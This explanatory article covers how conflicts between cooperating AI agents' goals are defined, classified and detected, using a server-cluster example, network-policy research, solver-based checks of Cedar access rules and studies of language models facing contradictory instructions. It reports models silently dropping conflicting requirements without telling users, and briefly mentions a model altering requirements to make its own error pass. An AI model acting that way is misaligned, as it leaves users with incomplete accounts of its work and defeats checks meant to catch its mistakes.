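# Resolving conflicts between the goals of cooperating AI agents

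## What goal conflicts are, and how static and dynamic conflicts differ

In a multi-agent system, several programs act on the same machines, network or documents, and each works towards a goal assigned by a person or organisation. A goal conflict occurs when the agents have no joint course of action that meets all of their goals. Researchers were already working on the problem in the 1990s. Requirements engineers, who turn the purposes of a planned system into specifications, dealt with inconsistencies between the wishes of different stakeholders, while people who ran large distributed systems dealt with clashes between management rules. Both lines of work also apply to the AI agents that now run parts of networks and computing clusters.

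### Agents, goals and policies

An agent is a program with a goal and some freedom in how to pursue it. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) uses the word only for components that have a choice of behaviour, and includes people and devices as well as software. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent has an owner, who delegates operational goals to it. Network engineers call these goals "intents". The paper also separates agents that change the network from agents that only observe and report. A reporting agent can mislead its peers, but because it changes nothing itself, it enters a conflict only through the agents that act on its reports.

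A goal is a condition that an agent must bring about, maintain or avoid. Van Lamsweerde gives each type a logical pattern. An "achieve" goal requires that a target condition hold at some future moment. A "maintain" goal requires that it hold in every future state, and an "avoid" goal requires that it never hold, though both allow stated exceptions. Soft goals, such as minimising costs, have no clear-cut test of whether a system has satisfied them. An agent told to spend as little as possible can do better or worse but never strictly fails. If it has a fixed spending limit instead, it can fail, and another agent's goal can make that failure unavoidable. Goals can therefore be in strict conflict only if there is a definite test of whether each is satisfied.

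Policies limit the means agents can use to pursue their goals. In *Conflict analysis for management policies*, Lupu and Sloman (1997) distinguish authorisation policies, which set out what a managing component may or may not do to a set of objects, from obligation policies, which set out what it must or must not do. Policies can conflict regardless of the agents' goals, as when one obliges a manager to carry out an action that another forbids. Lupu and Sloman also mention a subtler case, in which two policies let the same manager sign cheques and approve payments. The policies don't contradict each other, but together they break the principle of separation of duties, which is not part of either policy.

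### Why cooperating agents conflict

Agents don't have to be hostile to come into conflict. Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues (1999), in *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that autonomy combined with bounded rationality (a limited capacity to work out the best choice) is enough to make conflict ubiquitous. Conflict gets worse when the agents have different sets of goals or answer to different companies or users. Conflicts arise over scarce resources and interdependent tasks. For example, one agent may need a result from a second agent by a certain time while holding the resource that the second agent needs to produce it.

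Those two agents can resolve their conflict if the first leaves the resource free for an agreed interval and the second commits to a deadline. A central planner with full knowledge of every agent's abilities, constraints and goals could find such arrangements in advance, though Wagner and colleagues think central planning is often undesirable in these systems and sometimes impossible. Sometimes the agents can't find an acceptable arrangement. They may then have to change their goals, which Wagner and colleagues treat as a separate, higher level of negotiation. This can happen to cooperative agents as well as self-interested ones.

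Goals usually conflict because different people wrote them. Van Lamsweerde traces conflicts to multiple viewpoints and concerns, and treats them as normal in requirements work. For example, a manager who answers to customers may set a response-time target that can't be met within the budget set by a manager who answers for spending. Each goal is sensible on its own, and nobody may have compared the two.

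### Two agents and one cluster

Suppose a company runs a website on a cluster of identical machines, and two agents share control over how many of them are switched on. The latency agent must keep response times short, for which it needs one machine per 10 requests a second. The cost agent must keep the cluster at 60 machines or fewer. Write r for the number of requests a second and m for the number of machines. Both agents succeed when

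r/10 ≤ m ≤ 60.

At 500 requests a second, the latency agent needs 50 machines and the cost agent allows up to 60, so any number from 50 to 60 satisfies both goals. At 600 requests a second, only 60 works. At 700, the latency agent needs 70 machines but the cost agent still allows only 60, so no number satisfies both. The goals stayed the same while demand rose, and if demand falls back to 500, the conflict disappears without anyone resolving it.

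If the latency agent's goal were instead to keep at least 70 machines running at all times, the two goals would be incompatible even at three in the morning with no visitors on the site. Anyone could see this by reading the goals together, before switching on any machines.

The agents in both versions control the same quantity, which is not harmful in itself. Lupu and Sloman point out that conflicts can arise when different policies apply to some of the same objects, but that such overlaps do not always produce conflicts, and that preventing overlaps is neither desirable nor possible.

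### Disagreements and poor coordination

A disagreement about facts can look like a goal conflict. Suppose demand is 500 requests a second, but a faulty sensor reports 700 to the latency agent. The latency agent asks for 70 machines, the cost agent refuses to go above 60, and the dispute looks like the real conflict that occurs when demand is 700. Repairing the sensor ends the dispute, because 50 machines satisfy both agents. In a real goal conflict, the agents can agree on every fact and still find no number of machines that satisfies both. Janz and colleagues therefore leave incompatible views of the network to the layer of the system that keeps the agents' data consistent, and treat them as relevant to conflict only to the extent that they push agents towards divergent actions. Bad data can also hide a conflict. If demand is 700 and both agents read 500, they will agree to run 50 machines,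 and users will have to wait.

The other kind is poor coordination on a shared goal. If two latency agents manage the same cluster and demand rises from 400 to 500 requests a second, they may each leave it to the other to add machines. The site then slows down, although both agents had the same goal and could easily have met it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this miscoordination and reserves "conflict" for failures that stem from differing goals. Differing goals are not enough for a goal conflict in the strict sense, however. If the cost agent cuts the cluster to 45 machines at 500 requests a second, the latency agent fails, but 50 machines would have satisfied both.

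Janz and colleagues do not draw this line, and treat any unresolved conflict as a lack of coordination. That seems right for the cluster with 45 machines, where the agents missed a solution that existed. It fits the cluster at 700 requests a second less well. No number is both at least 70 and at most 60, however well the agents coordinate, so one of the owners has to accept less than the goal they wrote.

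### Boundary conditions

Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, call goals divergent if they are compatible in general but become incompatible in a particular circumstance, which they call a boundary condition. They treat divergence as a weaker form of conflict that occurs frequently in practice, and logical contradiction as a special case of divergence.

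Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, spell out the definition. Take a set of goals and a set of domain properties, meaning facts about the world that hold whatever the agents do. A condition B is a boundary condition if it passes three tests:

1. Inconsistency: the domain properties, B and all the goals cannot be true together.
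2. Minimality: take away any one of the goals, and the rest can be true together with B and the domain properties.
3. Non-triviality: B is not just the statement that the goals are not all satisfied.

In the cluster, B is "demand rises above 600 requests a second". It passes the first test because no number of machines can then satisfy both agents. It passes the second because the cluster could grow to 70 machines without the cost agent's cap, or stay at 60 without the latency agent's goal. It passes the third because it describes demand, which neither agent controls, so an engineer can learn something from it that they couldn't learn from "one of the goals fails".

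The minimality test also rules out conditions that can never occur. Suppose a gateway in front of the website turns away all traffic above 550 requests a second. That limit is a domain property, and demand above 600 contradicts it, so "demand above 600" is no longer a boundary condition. Because the system cannot reach the state in which the two goals would clash, they do not conflict.

Degiovanni and colleagues illustrate the definition with the controller of a pump in a mine. One goal is that the pump be on when the water is above a high threshold, and another is that it be off when there is methane in the mine. The goals are logically consistent, since the controller can satisfy both as long as the water stays low or methane never appears, so a check for whether some history satisfies all the goals will pass them. But they conflict when the water is high and methane is present at the same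 time. Their software derives such boundary conditions from the goals alone, before the system is built. *ACoRe* (2023), a later paper on resolving such conflicts automatically, uses the same definition and the same mine example. In its approach, one first finds the boundary conditions, then assesses how likely and how severe each one is, and only then attempts a remedy.

So an engineer can know a boundary condition long before the system runs, but not whether it holds at a given moment. The figure of 600 comes from subtraction and division, but finding out which side of it the cluster is on requires measuring current traffic.

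The calculation is also only as accurate as the model behind it. The figure of 600 is based on each machine handling 10 requests a second. If users start sending heavier requests and a machine can handle only 8, the boundary drops to 480. At 500 requests a second, the latency agent then needs 63 machines, which is more than the cap allows, but an alarm set at 600 does not go off.

### Two senses of "static" and "dynamic"

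The usual way to sort conflicts is by when they can be detected. Charalambides, Flegkas and colleagues (2009), in *Policy conflict analysis for diffserv quality of service management*, studied the policies internet providers use to divide bandwidth among classes of traffic. They call a conflict static if off-line analysis can detect it when an administrator writes the policies, and dynamic if it depends on the system's current state and can be detected only when the system enforces the policies.

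The second definition combines two distinctions that do not always coincide. One is whether anyone can detect the conflict before the agents run. The other is whether the goals are impossible to meet together in every state or only in some.

Charalambides and colleagues describe a dynamic conflict between two modules that manage bandwidth. A planning module sets an upper bound on the bandwidth for a class of traffic. A second module, working at run time, raises the allocation for that class, say by 10%, whenever an alarm signals heavy use of a link. If the new allocation exceeds the upper bound, the two modules' policies conflict. As in the cluster, there is a fixed limit and a request that grows with demand. The conflict is dynamic because it depends on traffic, but an expert writes the rule for detecting it before the traffic arrives, so the system only has to detect at run time that the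 rule's condition has become true.

Crossing the two questions gives four cases, all of which the cluster can produce.

| | Someone can work it out before the agents run | It comes to light only once they run |
|---|---|---|
| Goals impossible together in every state | A fixed floor of 70 machines against a cap of 60 | A fixed floor of 50 machines, where the hosting company supplies at most 45 and nobody recorded the limit |
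| Goals impossible together in some states | One machine per 10 requests against a cap of 60: the boundary of 600 is calculable, though current demand is not | The same goals after requests have grown heavier and the boundary has slipped to 480 |

A static conflict is one that a person or program can find from the written goals and the known fixed limits before the agents run. Whether a dynamic conflict is present depends on the current state of the system, so only observation at run time can confirm it. The clash at 700 requests a second is therefore dynamic, even though its boundary condition was available from the start.

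The conflict over the unrecorded limit of 45 machines is hard to classify, because the limit does not change with the state of the system, yet nobody could have found it on paper. Once an engineer writes the limit down, the conflict becomes static, although nothing in the cluster has changed. Whether a conflict is static therefore depends partly on how complete the documentation is.

Charalambides and colleagues describe another borderline case, a conflict they list as possible either at specification time or at run time. The module that admits new traffic has a minimum and a maximum setting, along with two alarm thresholds, "critical" and "very critical". A conflict arises if the maximum is below the very critical threshold or the minimum is above the critical one. An administrator can cause this by entering the wrong numbers, and a check at specification time will find it. But the running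 system also recalculates both settings in response to alarms, so it can reach the same conflict even if the initial settings were sound. The same would be true of the cluster if the cost agent could revise its own cap. If the agent cut the cap from 60 to 45 when the month's budget ran low, 500 requests a second, which had caused no conflict before, would now cause one.

Whether a conflict is static or dynamic determines who can respond to it. With a static conflict, an administrator has time to amend the policies, and according to Charalambides and colleagues that is what typically happens. A dynamic conflict requires a process that monitors the running system and a response that works without waiting for a person. Without automation, they warn, the consequences may be catastrophic, particularly for services that cannot tolerate delay. If the boundary condition is known, the owners can decide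 in advance what should happen above 600 requests a second, and the system only has to detect when the rate exceeds that limit.

### Five types of conflict

Janz and colleagues classify conflicts by what is in conflict. Their classification covers any set of incompatible actions, which is broader than goal conflict in the strict sense. Their paper is an Internet-Draft, a proposal circulated within the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It is work in progress with no official standing. The first version is dated 10 June 2026 and expires on 12 December 2026 unless replaced.

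A hard contradiction is a pair of demands that no plan, resource allocation or order of execution can satisfy together. In the draft's example, taken from an earlier telecommunications standard, one goal keeps a radio cell's throughput below 5 megabits a second, while another requires more than 8 from the same cell. The conflict between the fixed minimum of 70 machines and the cap of 60 is also a hard contradiction.

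A soft contradiction is a pair of demands that pull in opposite directions but are not necessarily irreconcilable, such as a minimum bandwidth and a maximum cost. More bandwidth usually costs more, but it is generally impossible to tell in advance whether a given pair of thresholds can both be met. Janz and colleagues consider this the most common type in operation. The cluster with the demand-driven goal is an unusually simple example, because the ratio of machines to requests is known, so the point at which the demands become incompatible can be calculated.

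Action and ordering conflicts arise when two agents act on the same thing and the result depends on who goes first. Suppose a cluster has 60 machines and demand is 500. The latency agent sets the number of machines to 50, and the cost agent cuts whatever number it finds by 10%. If the cost agent goes first, it cuts the cluster to 54 machines and the latency agent then sets it to 50, which satisfies both goals. If the cost agent goes second, the cluster ends at 45 and the latency agent fails to meet its goal. Running the cost agent first resolves the conflict, so the conflict is between the agents' actions rather than their goals.

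In an impact-level conflict, the agents act on different things, but the effects of one action undo the purpose of the other. In the draft's example, one function tilts an antenna to improve coverage while a power-saving feature cancels the gain. In the cluster, the cost agent might move the database to a cheaper server while the latency agent adds web machines, which then all wait for the database. Janz and colleagues rate this as the hardest type because the conflict occurs in the running system and does not appear in any specification.

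In the last type, a goal conflicts with a constraint that is not itself a goal, such as a standing policy in a lower layer, a manually entered configuration, or a built-in rule. The hosting company's limit of 45 machines is one such constraint. Unlike the other types, this one involves no other agent to bargain with. Janz and colleagues suggest either restating the constraint as a goal, so that it has an owner and can be negotiated, or setting a fixed order of precedence between the two.

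Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) think the choice of remedy depends less on a conflict's type than on when it appears. Some conflicts show when someone inspects the specifications, goals and plans, while others emerge only when the system tries to fulfil all the goals together. In *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination*, their slides on the draft for a meeting in Vienna, they place hard contradictions, ordering conflicts and clashes with non-goals mostly in the first group, and soft and impact-level conflicts mostly in the second. They add that emergent conflicts dominate live operation. That may well be true, but they offer it as a judgement, without counts from real networks.

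Inspectable conflicts are mostly static and emergent ones mostly dynamic, but a conflict found by inspecting a plan can also be dynamic, because the agent may have made the plan only seconds earlier. For example, when demand reaches 700 and the latency agent draws up a plan for 70 machines, a checker can compare the plan with the cap and stop it before it is carried out. That conflict is inspectable, but it is also dynamic because the plan didn't exist until demand rose.

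Other conflicts do not show up on inspection. The draft describes a network operator enlarging a "slice", a share of the network set aside for one service. A radio function adjusts within a fraction of a second, taking capacity from a neighbouring slice, but a transport function, which recalculates routes and queues, needs seconds or minutes to catch up. Meanwhile, admission control lets in new sessions at the larger quota. Until the transport function catches up, the neighbouring slice misses its latency target, even though each function does its job correctly and a checker that reads the requests one at a time finds nothing wrong.

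## Finding static conflicts before the agents run

A person can easily see that a minimum of 70 machines conflicts with a maximum of 60. But a network operator may have thousands of policies written by many people, too many for anyone to compare each one with all the others. A program can do this in four steps. It converts the policies into a form it can compare, picks out those that apply to the same thing at the same time, tests them against detection rules, and reports each conflict with the reason for it.

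### Translation and overlap

A policy that a program can check is a record with fixed fields. Charalambides and colleagues use a policy language called Ponder, in which each entry gives the event that triggers the policy, the component that carries it out (the subject), the object it acts on (the target), the action and its numerical values, and any limit on when it applies, such as 08:00 to 18:00. Administrators usually think in broader terms, so a refinement step first breaks their directives into such entries. In the cluster, "keep at least 70 machines running" would become an entry with the latency agent as subject, the cluster as target, "set minimum to 70" as the action, and no time limit.

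The program then looks for entries that overlap. Charalambides and colleagues give the example of two policies that raise the bandwidth of a traffic class, one by 10% and the other by 500 kilobits a second. Both do the same job, so the system should apply only one. They conflict only if the same event triggers both, they apply to the same link and class, and their hours overlap. Similarly, a minimum of 70 machines during office hours does not conflict with a maximum of 60 at night, because the hours do not overlap.

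Many overlaps are harmless, so Lupu and Sloman also discuss leaving out those that an order of precedence already settles, which shortens the list a person has to review.

### Conflicts that need knowledge of the application

A program can detect some conflicts from the form of the rules alone. If one policy permits an agent to restart a server and another forbids it, the program can report the conflict without any information about servers. Charalambides and colleagues call these modality conflicts, a term that also covers conflicts between an obligation and a prohibition. The conditions for them are the same in every application, so an engineer only has to write the detection rules once.

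Other conflicts depend on facts that are in neither policy. In *Generic policy conflict handling using a priori models*, Kempter and Danciu describe two policies that both take effect at 8 am. One switches on a set of terminals. The other switches off the DHCP server, the machine that hands out network addresses, and installs a security patch on it. The terminals need the DHCP server to start up, so the first policy can't achieve its purpose, even though the two policies have different targets and don't contradict each other.

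Kempter and Danciu find such conflicts with a model of the system that records which components depend on which. From the model they derive a condition that must always hold: if a terminal is on, the server it depends on is on too. They then write down what each action does to the state of its target, and go through the possible pairs of actions to see which can break the condition. There are four pairs:

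- Switching the server on and the terminal off never breaks it.
- Switching both on breaks it if the terminal goes first.
- Switching both off breaks it if the server goes first.
- Switching the server off and the terminal on breaks it in either order.

They state the condition for any two components with this kind of dependency, so nobody has to work it out again for each terminal. But the method relies on a complete model. If nobody has recorded that the terminals need the server, the program will miss the conflict. A filter that only looks for shared targets would also discard the pair before any rule could test it, so the search for overlaps has to follow dependencies too.

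### A detection rule step by step

One rule in Charalambides and colleagues' tool is that a traffic class with a higher priority should not have a lower quality level than a class beneath it. The quality level is a number between 0 and 1, roughly how confident the provider wants to be that the class gets the service it was promised. In their example, one policy sets the level for the high-priority class, EF, to 0.8, and another sets the level for a lower class, AF1, to 0.9, so together they break the rule.

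The tool expresses its rules in the event calculus, a logic for describing how events change what is true over time. The priority rule needs only one piece of it, a statement of the form holdsAt(F, T), which means that F is true at time T. F can be "this policy is in force", and it can also be "there is a conflict". The rule says that a priority conflict holds at time T if four conditions are met:

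1. A policy P1 is in force at T and sets the quality level of class A to a.
2. A policy P2 is in force at T and sets the quality level of class B to b.
3. Either A has the higher priority and a < b, or B has the higher priority and b < a.
4. P1 and P2 are different policies.

The program tries to replace the letters with values from its stored policies. All four conditions are true when A is EF, B is AF1, a is 0.8 and b is 0.9. The program needs a separate record of the network's classes to check the third condition, because neither policy mentions priority.

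To find a match, the program has to fill in every letter, so it can report the two policies, the two classes and the two values as the explanation. An administrator then has to correct the policies by hand, which Charalambides and colleagues conclude is unavoidable here. Raising EF to 0.9 or lowering AF1 to 0.8 would remove the conflict, but the policies give no basis for choosing between these changes, and either one affects the service the whole network can offer. Ranking the two policies would not help much, because the values themselves conflict and someone would still have to choose new ones.

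### The cost of comparing every pair

N policies form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of policies roughly quadruples the work. Charalambides and colleagues timed their tool on a 2 GHz laptop-class processor and found this quadratic growth. Checking 2,500 policies of a single type for redundancy took 39 seconds.

The paper gives the number of comparisons in that run as 1,999,000, but its own formula gives that figure for 2,000 policies and 3,123,750 for the 2,500 in the run. The larger number also matches the run's time of 39 seconds. In another of the paper's tests, the tool made 781,250 comparisons in 9.7 seconds, or about 80,000 a second, and at that speed it would make about 3.1 million in 39 seconds.

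Sorting the policies by what they set saves time, because the program needs to fully compare only policies of the same type. Spreading the 2,500 policies over two types cut the time by 49%, and spreading them over three types cut it by 66%. The priority rule needed only half as many comparisons as the redundancy rule on the same policies, but it was on average 52% slower because looking up relative priorities takes longer than matching actions.

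A run time of 39 seconds is acceptable for a check done before deployment. Ten times as many policies of one type would take about a hundred times as long, or a little over an hour on the same machine. Once a set has passed, a new policy needs to be compared only with the policies already in the set.

### What pairwise checks miss

Suppose three agents each reserve 40% of the same network link. Any two of them need only 80% of its capacity, but all three together need 120%. A program that compares the agents two at a time will miss this conflict, even if it knows the link's capacity.

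Charalambides and colleagues class this kind of conflict as static, and define it by adding up the shares of all the traffic classes and comparing the total with 100%. A rule like that works well, but only for quantities that an expert thought to add up. The general alternative is to test every group of three policies, then every group of four, and so on, which soon takes too long. A set of 2,500 policies contains about 2.6 billion groups of three. At 80,000 tests a second, testing them all would take nine hours, and testing the groups of four would take nearly eight months.

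### Checking a whole set with a solver

A constraint solver avoids this by taking all the conditions at once. It looks for values of the unknown quantities that meet every condition, or establishes that there are none. For the three agents, write a, b and c for their shares of the link:

a ≥ 40, b ≥ 40, c ≥ 40, a + b + c ≤ 100.

The first three conditions make the sum at least 120, so no values satisfy all four and the solver reports a conflict. Without the third agent, the solver would return values that work, such as a = 40 and b = 40. Many solvers can also return a smaller group of conditions that cannot all be met together, which is useful when three goals out of a thousand cause the conflict.

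Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies solvers to Cedar, its open-source language for access rules. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids a set of requests, and the system allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a compiler that turns the policies into formulas for an SMT solver, which handles text and sets as well as numbers. To compare two versions of a policy set, the solver searches for a request that one version allows and the other refuses.

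Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, works through the simpler question of whether a policy denies every request. The example policy lets users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses. The solver searches for a request that the policy allows and finds one, in which Alice enrols in a course called "Lean 101". If no such request existed, the solver would prove that the policy denies everything, which testing with sample requests cannot do. Torlak proved, with the proof assistant Lean, that analyses built this way miss no violations and raise no false alarms, provided that the solver is correct.

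A toolkit based on this work has been public since June 2025. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the toolkit checks for permits that another permit makes redundant, permits with contradictory conditions, permits that a forbid completely overrides, and policy sets that deny every request for a given kind of action.

The last check can find conflicts that comparing policies in pairs would miss. For example, a permit might let maintenance agents restart servers in Dublin or Frankfurt, while one forbid covers Dublin and another covers Frankfurt. Each forbid alone leaves one city open, but together they cancel the permit entirely. If no other policy permits restarts, an agent with the goal of keeping those servers healthy can never restart one.

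The analysis is fast on small sets of policies. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications with between 2 and 15 policies each. The median query took less than 40 milliseconds, and the tool found likely mistakes in three applications, where one policy made another redundant. AWS also runs a production version. The example applications have far fewer policies than a large company would, but Torlak notes that Zelkova, a related solver-based tool for AWS's other access language, handles a billion queries a day.

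Cedar is of limited use for goal conflicts because it covers only permissions. A Cedar policy can permit an agent to add machines, but it can't require the agent to keep 70 running. To find out whether the policies make a goal unattainable, an engineer has to list the actions the goal requires and use the solver to check whether the policies ever allow them. The speed also comes partly from restrictions on the language. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough that a solver can in principle always answer such questions, but there is no such guarantee for goals that involve arbitrary arithmetic.

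### Goals in ordinary language

People usually give language-model agents their goals in ordinary sentences, which none of these tools can read. A language model could instead read all the goals and look for conflicts. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang et al., 2025) tested how well models do this, and whether they mention conflicts without being asked to look for them.

The researchers started with 100 writing and planning tasks, such as an email asking for a product demonstration. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, add requirements on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, and then add others that contradicted the existing ones. For example, one email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human annotators corrected the results and revised any conflict that was open to dispute. This produced 864 instructions with one conflict each, in addition to the 100 originals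 with none.

In the detection test, a model read an instruction and answered yes or no to whether it contained a conflict. The score, F1, combines the share of reported conflicts that were real with the share of real conflicts that the model reported. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 91.5%, followed by Claude-4.5-Sonnet with 87.3%. GPT-4o scored 84.9%. Models were better at detecting a clash between two requirements of the same type, such as two lengths, than a clash between types, such as a required phrase and a required style. Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 92.7% on clashes within a type and 74.6% on clashes between types.

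The scores in the middle of the ranking are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "yes" would score about 66% on these data. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.9%, and several smaller models scored well below the 49% expected from random guessing.

In the second test, six models received the conflicting instructions as ordinary tasks. When there were one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text in 97.5% of cases, meeting some requirements and dropping others without comment. Claude-4.5-Sonnet did best, but it mentioned the conflict in only 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36% of cases, and in 9% it chose a solution itself and said so. The Claude models acknowledged conflicts more often when there were more of them. Claude-3.5-Sonnet did so in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and in 64% with five or six.

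So GPT-4o can usually find a conflict when asked, but hardly ever reports one otherwise. The obvious remedy is to tell models to check for conflicts first and ask for clarification if they find any. He and colleagues tried this with four models:

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the extra prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asked although there was no conflict, with the prompt |
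|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

The prompt works, but it causes many false alarms. If one instruction in ten contained a conflict, about four out of five of GPT-4o's queries would be unnecessary, and users would probably soon stop reading them.

Newer models are not obviously more likely to mention conflicts. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families with instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as different naming styles for the same data field. The instructions came from sources that agents deal with in practice, including the operator, the user, the output of a tool and a note saved from an earlier session. When given two conflicting instructions, the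 models mentioned the conflict or hedged in 0.14% to 2.92% of the replies that followed one of them, depending on the model.

That range is not directly comparable with the 45% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet. Laddha and colleagues searched for fixed keywords, which can miss unusual phrasing, and excluded replies in which the model stopped to ask a question instead of acting. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

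The two studies also differ on which of two conflicting instructions models tend to follow. He and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow a requirement that came later in the prompt. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, models followed the first of two conflicting lines in a single message between 72% and 95% of the time. Prompt writers therefore can't safely predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will drop.

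Conflicts are also harder to find in a system of several agents, because each agent may see only its own goal. An agent assigned to reduce latency can't report a conflict with a spending cap it has never read. Some program or person has to collect all the goals in one place. A model used to check them should name the conflicting goals as well as answer yes or no, which the detection test in *ConInstruct* did not require.

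It also needs a clear definition of conflict. *SEIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, sets out criteria for a model acting as judge. They sensibly count requirements as conflicting only if they are provably incompatible, such as one sentence and three paragraphs, and not merely because a tight word limit or a badly written request makes the task hard. However, they also require at least one pair of requirements to be mutually exclusive. The three agents that each reserve 40% of a link have no such pair, so a judge that followed this wording would report no conflict.

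### What translation can hide or invent

The other option is to have a model translate the goals into formal rules and have a solver check those rules for conflicts. The solver's answer is exact for the translated rules, but they may differ from what the goal's author meant.

He and colleagues found an example while preparing their data. One requirement asked for an email of 150 to 200 words and another for a brief email. They treated this as ambiguous because "brief" has no definite limit, but a formal rule needs a number. If the translator writes "at most 200 words", the two requirements are compatible, and if it writes "at most 100", they conflict. In the cluster, "keep spending low" could become a hard cap of 60 machines, which would create a false conflict with the latency goal on a busy afternoon. A real cap of 60 machines at any moment could become an average of 60 over the month,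 and the analysis would then miss a conflict that still exists in the cluster.

Even translating one set of formal rules into another can introduce a conflict that the original did not have. AWS describes a photo-sharing application with a single rule, under which users may view their own photos and any public image file. To make the rule easier to read, a developer splits it into three: owners may view their photos, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The third rule forbids some of what the first permits, and in Cedar a forbid always overrides a permit, so owners can no longer see their own private photos.

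Cedar's comparison tool caught the mistake by reporting that the new rules allowed less than the old ones. The developer then removed the forbid and moved the exception for private files into the second permit, and the tool confirmed that the two versions were equivalent. The tool could compare them only because the original rules were also written in a formal language. When the original goal is in English, the solver has nothing to compare the translation with.

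In *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks*, Hossain and Aljoby (2026) consider the step from ordinary language to network policies brittle and prone to conflicts. In their proposed system, a language model writes the policy in a fixed format, and a program sends it back for correction until the format is valid. The system then checks the policy against those already active before the network applies it, and refers any conflicts it can't resolve to the operator. The format check will catch a missing field but not a valid entry that differs from what the owner wanted, such as 600 machines instead of 60.

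*AutoCedar* (2026) deals with this by using already reviewed material to work out which requests a correct policy should allow before a model writes the Cedar policy. Because these requirements are fixed first, the model can't make its own mistake look correct by changing them to match. A solver then checks the policy against the requirements for every possible request, whereas a test suite would cover only a finite number. An error in the reviewed material would still get through, so someone who knows what the goals are for has to read the formal version, preferably alongside concrete cases. The owner of the photo application may not notice a misplaced `forbid` in a page of rules, but would object to a case in which Alice cannot open her own photo.

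## Finding dynamic conflicts while the system runs

Inspection can't catch every conflict. In the network-slice example of Janz and colleagues, a checker approves every request, but because of timing, enlarging one slice still harms the neighbouring "donor" slice that gives up capacity.

Suppose the radio function takes the capacity within half a second, while the transport function needs 60 seconds to update its routes and queue weights, and none of the requests include these times. For almost a minute, the donor slice has less capacity and the new sessions are arriving, but the queues still use the old weights. The donor slice misses its latency target, and its users at the edge of the cell get too little throughput. The conflict ends when the transport function finishes its update.

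Janz and colleagues conclude that, besides a checker for written requests, a system needs a way to try out actions before they take effect and a way to assess the damage afterwards. Both take more resources than a simple rule, so it makes sense to start with what rules can do at run time.

### Rules that wait for a risky action

A run-time rule can look much like the static rules in the previous section, except that one of its values comes from the running system. Charalambides and colleagues give the example of a module that adjusts the service rate of a bundle of traffic. One policy sets a minimum and a maximum for the rate, and other policies raise or lower it in response to alarms. A maximum-rate violation occurs if four conditions are met:

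1. A policy in force raises the rate of a bundle.
2. Another policy in force sets a maximum for the same bundle.
3. The module has calculated a new rate for it.
4. The new rate is above the maximum.

A matching rule covers cuts that go below the minimum.

The first condition also serves as a trigger. When the tool starts, it finds the actions in its detection rules that could cause a conflict and registers them with an event handler. The handler ignores everything else. When it intercepts a registered action, it starts a check for the one conflict that action could cause, so the tool doesn't have to search the whole set of policies.

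In a test with 100 policies, a bundle had a rate of 120 megabits a second, a minimum of 100 and a maximum of 150. An alarm triggered a policy that cut the rate by 25%, to 90. Rate cuts were on the handler's list, so it checked the new rate and found it was below the minimum. A corrective rule, of the kind described in the next section, then set the rate to 100. The whole cycle took at most 10 milliseconds, which Charalambides and colleagues consider acceptable even for delay-sensitive traffic, unless conflicts are extremely frequent. They ran the test on an emulated network, so the figure leaves out the delays of real equipment.

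Because the method observes actions, it can miss a conflict that begins without one. In the cluster, the latency and cost goals become incompatible as soon as demand passes 600 requests a second, before either agent has done anything. If the latency agent checks demand once a minute, the handler may detect the conflict a minute late, and if that agent has crashed, the handler will never detect it. A second trigger that monitors demand directly would solve this.

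A harder problem is that somebody has to write each rule in advance. In the slice example, every function stays within its own limits, so a rule about minimum and maximum rates would never fire.

### Rehearsing actions on a digital twin

A system can also find conflicts that no rule describes by simulating the proposed actions before carrying them out. Network engineers do this with a digital twin, a model of the network that they keep synchronized with the real one. The system feeds all the agents' proposed actions into the twin together, predicts the result, and rejects combinations that would violate a goal.

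Janz and colleagues recommend rehearsal for conflicts between the effects of different actions, if there is time. A controller that acts every half second can't wait five seconds for a simulation. The twin also has to reproduce the timing of events. If it skipped to when all the functions had settled, the donor slice would look healthy, because the harm occurs in the minute before.

A twin can also drift away from the network it models. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, measured what happens then. In their simulation, an energy-saving application wants a cell to transmit at 10 dBm (a hundredth of a watt), while a coverage application wants 46 dBm (about 40 watts). At each step, the twin tries 21 settings between the two requests and predicts the utility of each:

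utility = throughput − w × power,

where w is the weight that the operator gives to saving energy. The "regret" of a choice is the difference between its utility and that of the best available setting.

A program that always followed the twin's recommendations had zero regret when the twin was accurate. The researchers then introduced an error into the twin's value for the neighbouring cells' power. With a 10 dB error and a low energy weight, average regret rose to 11.19 and throughput was about 53 megabits a second.

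Their remedy is to keep checking the twin against reality. After each step, the program compares the predicted utility with the measured one and updates a running average of the error:

new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest error.

Once the average reaches 1, the program stops following the twin and returns to the setting that has worked best on the live network so far. With the same 10 dB error, this reduced the average regret to 0.55 and kept throughput at about 64 megabits a second.

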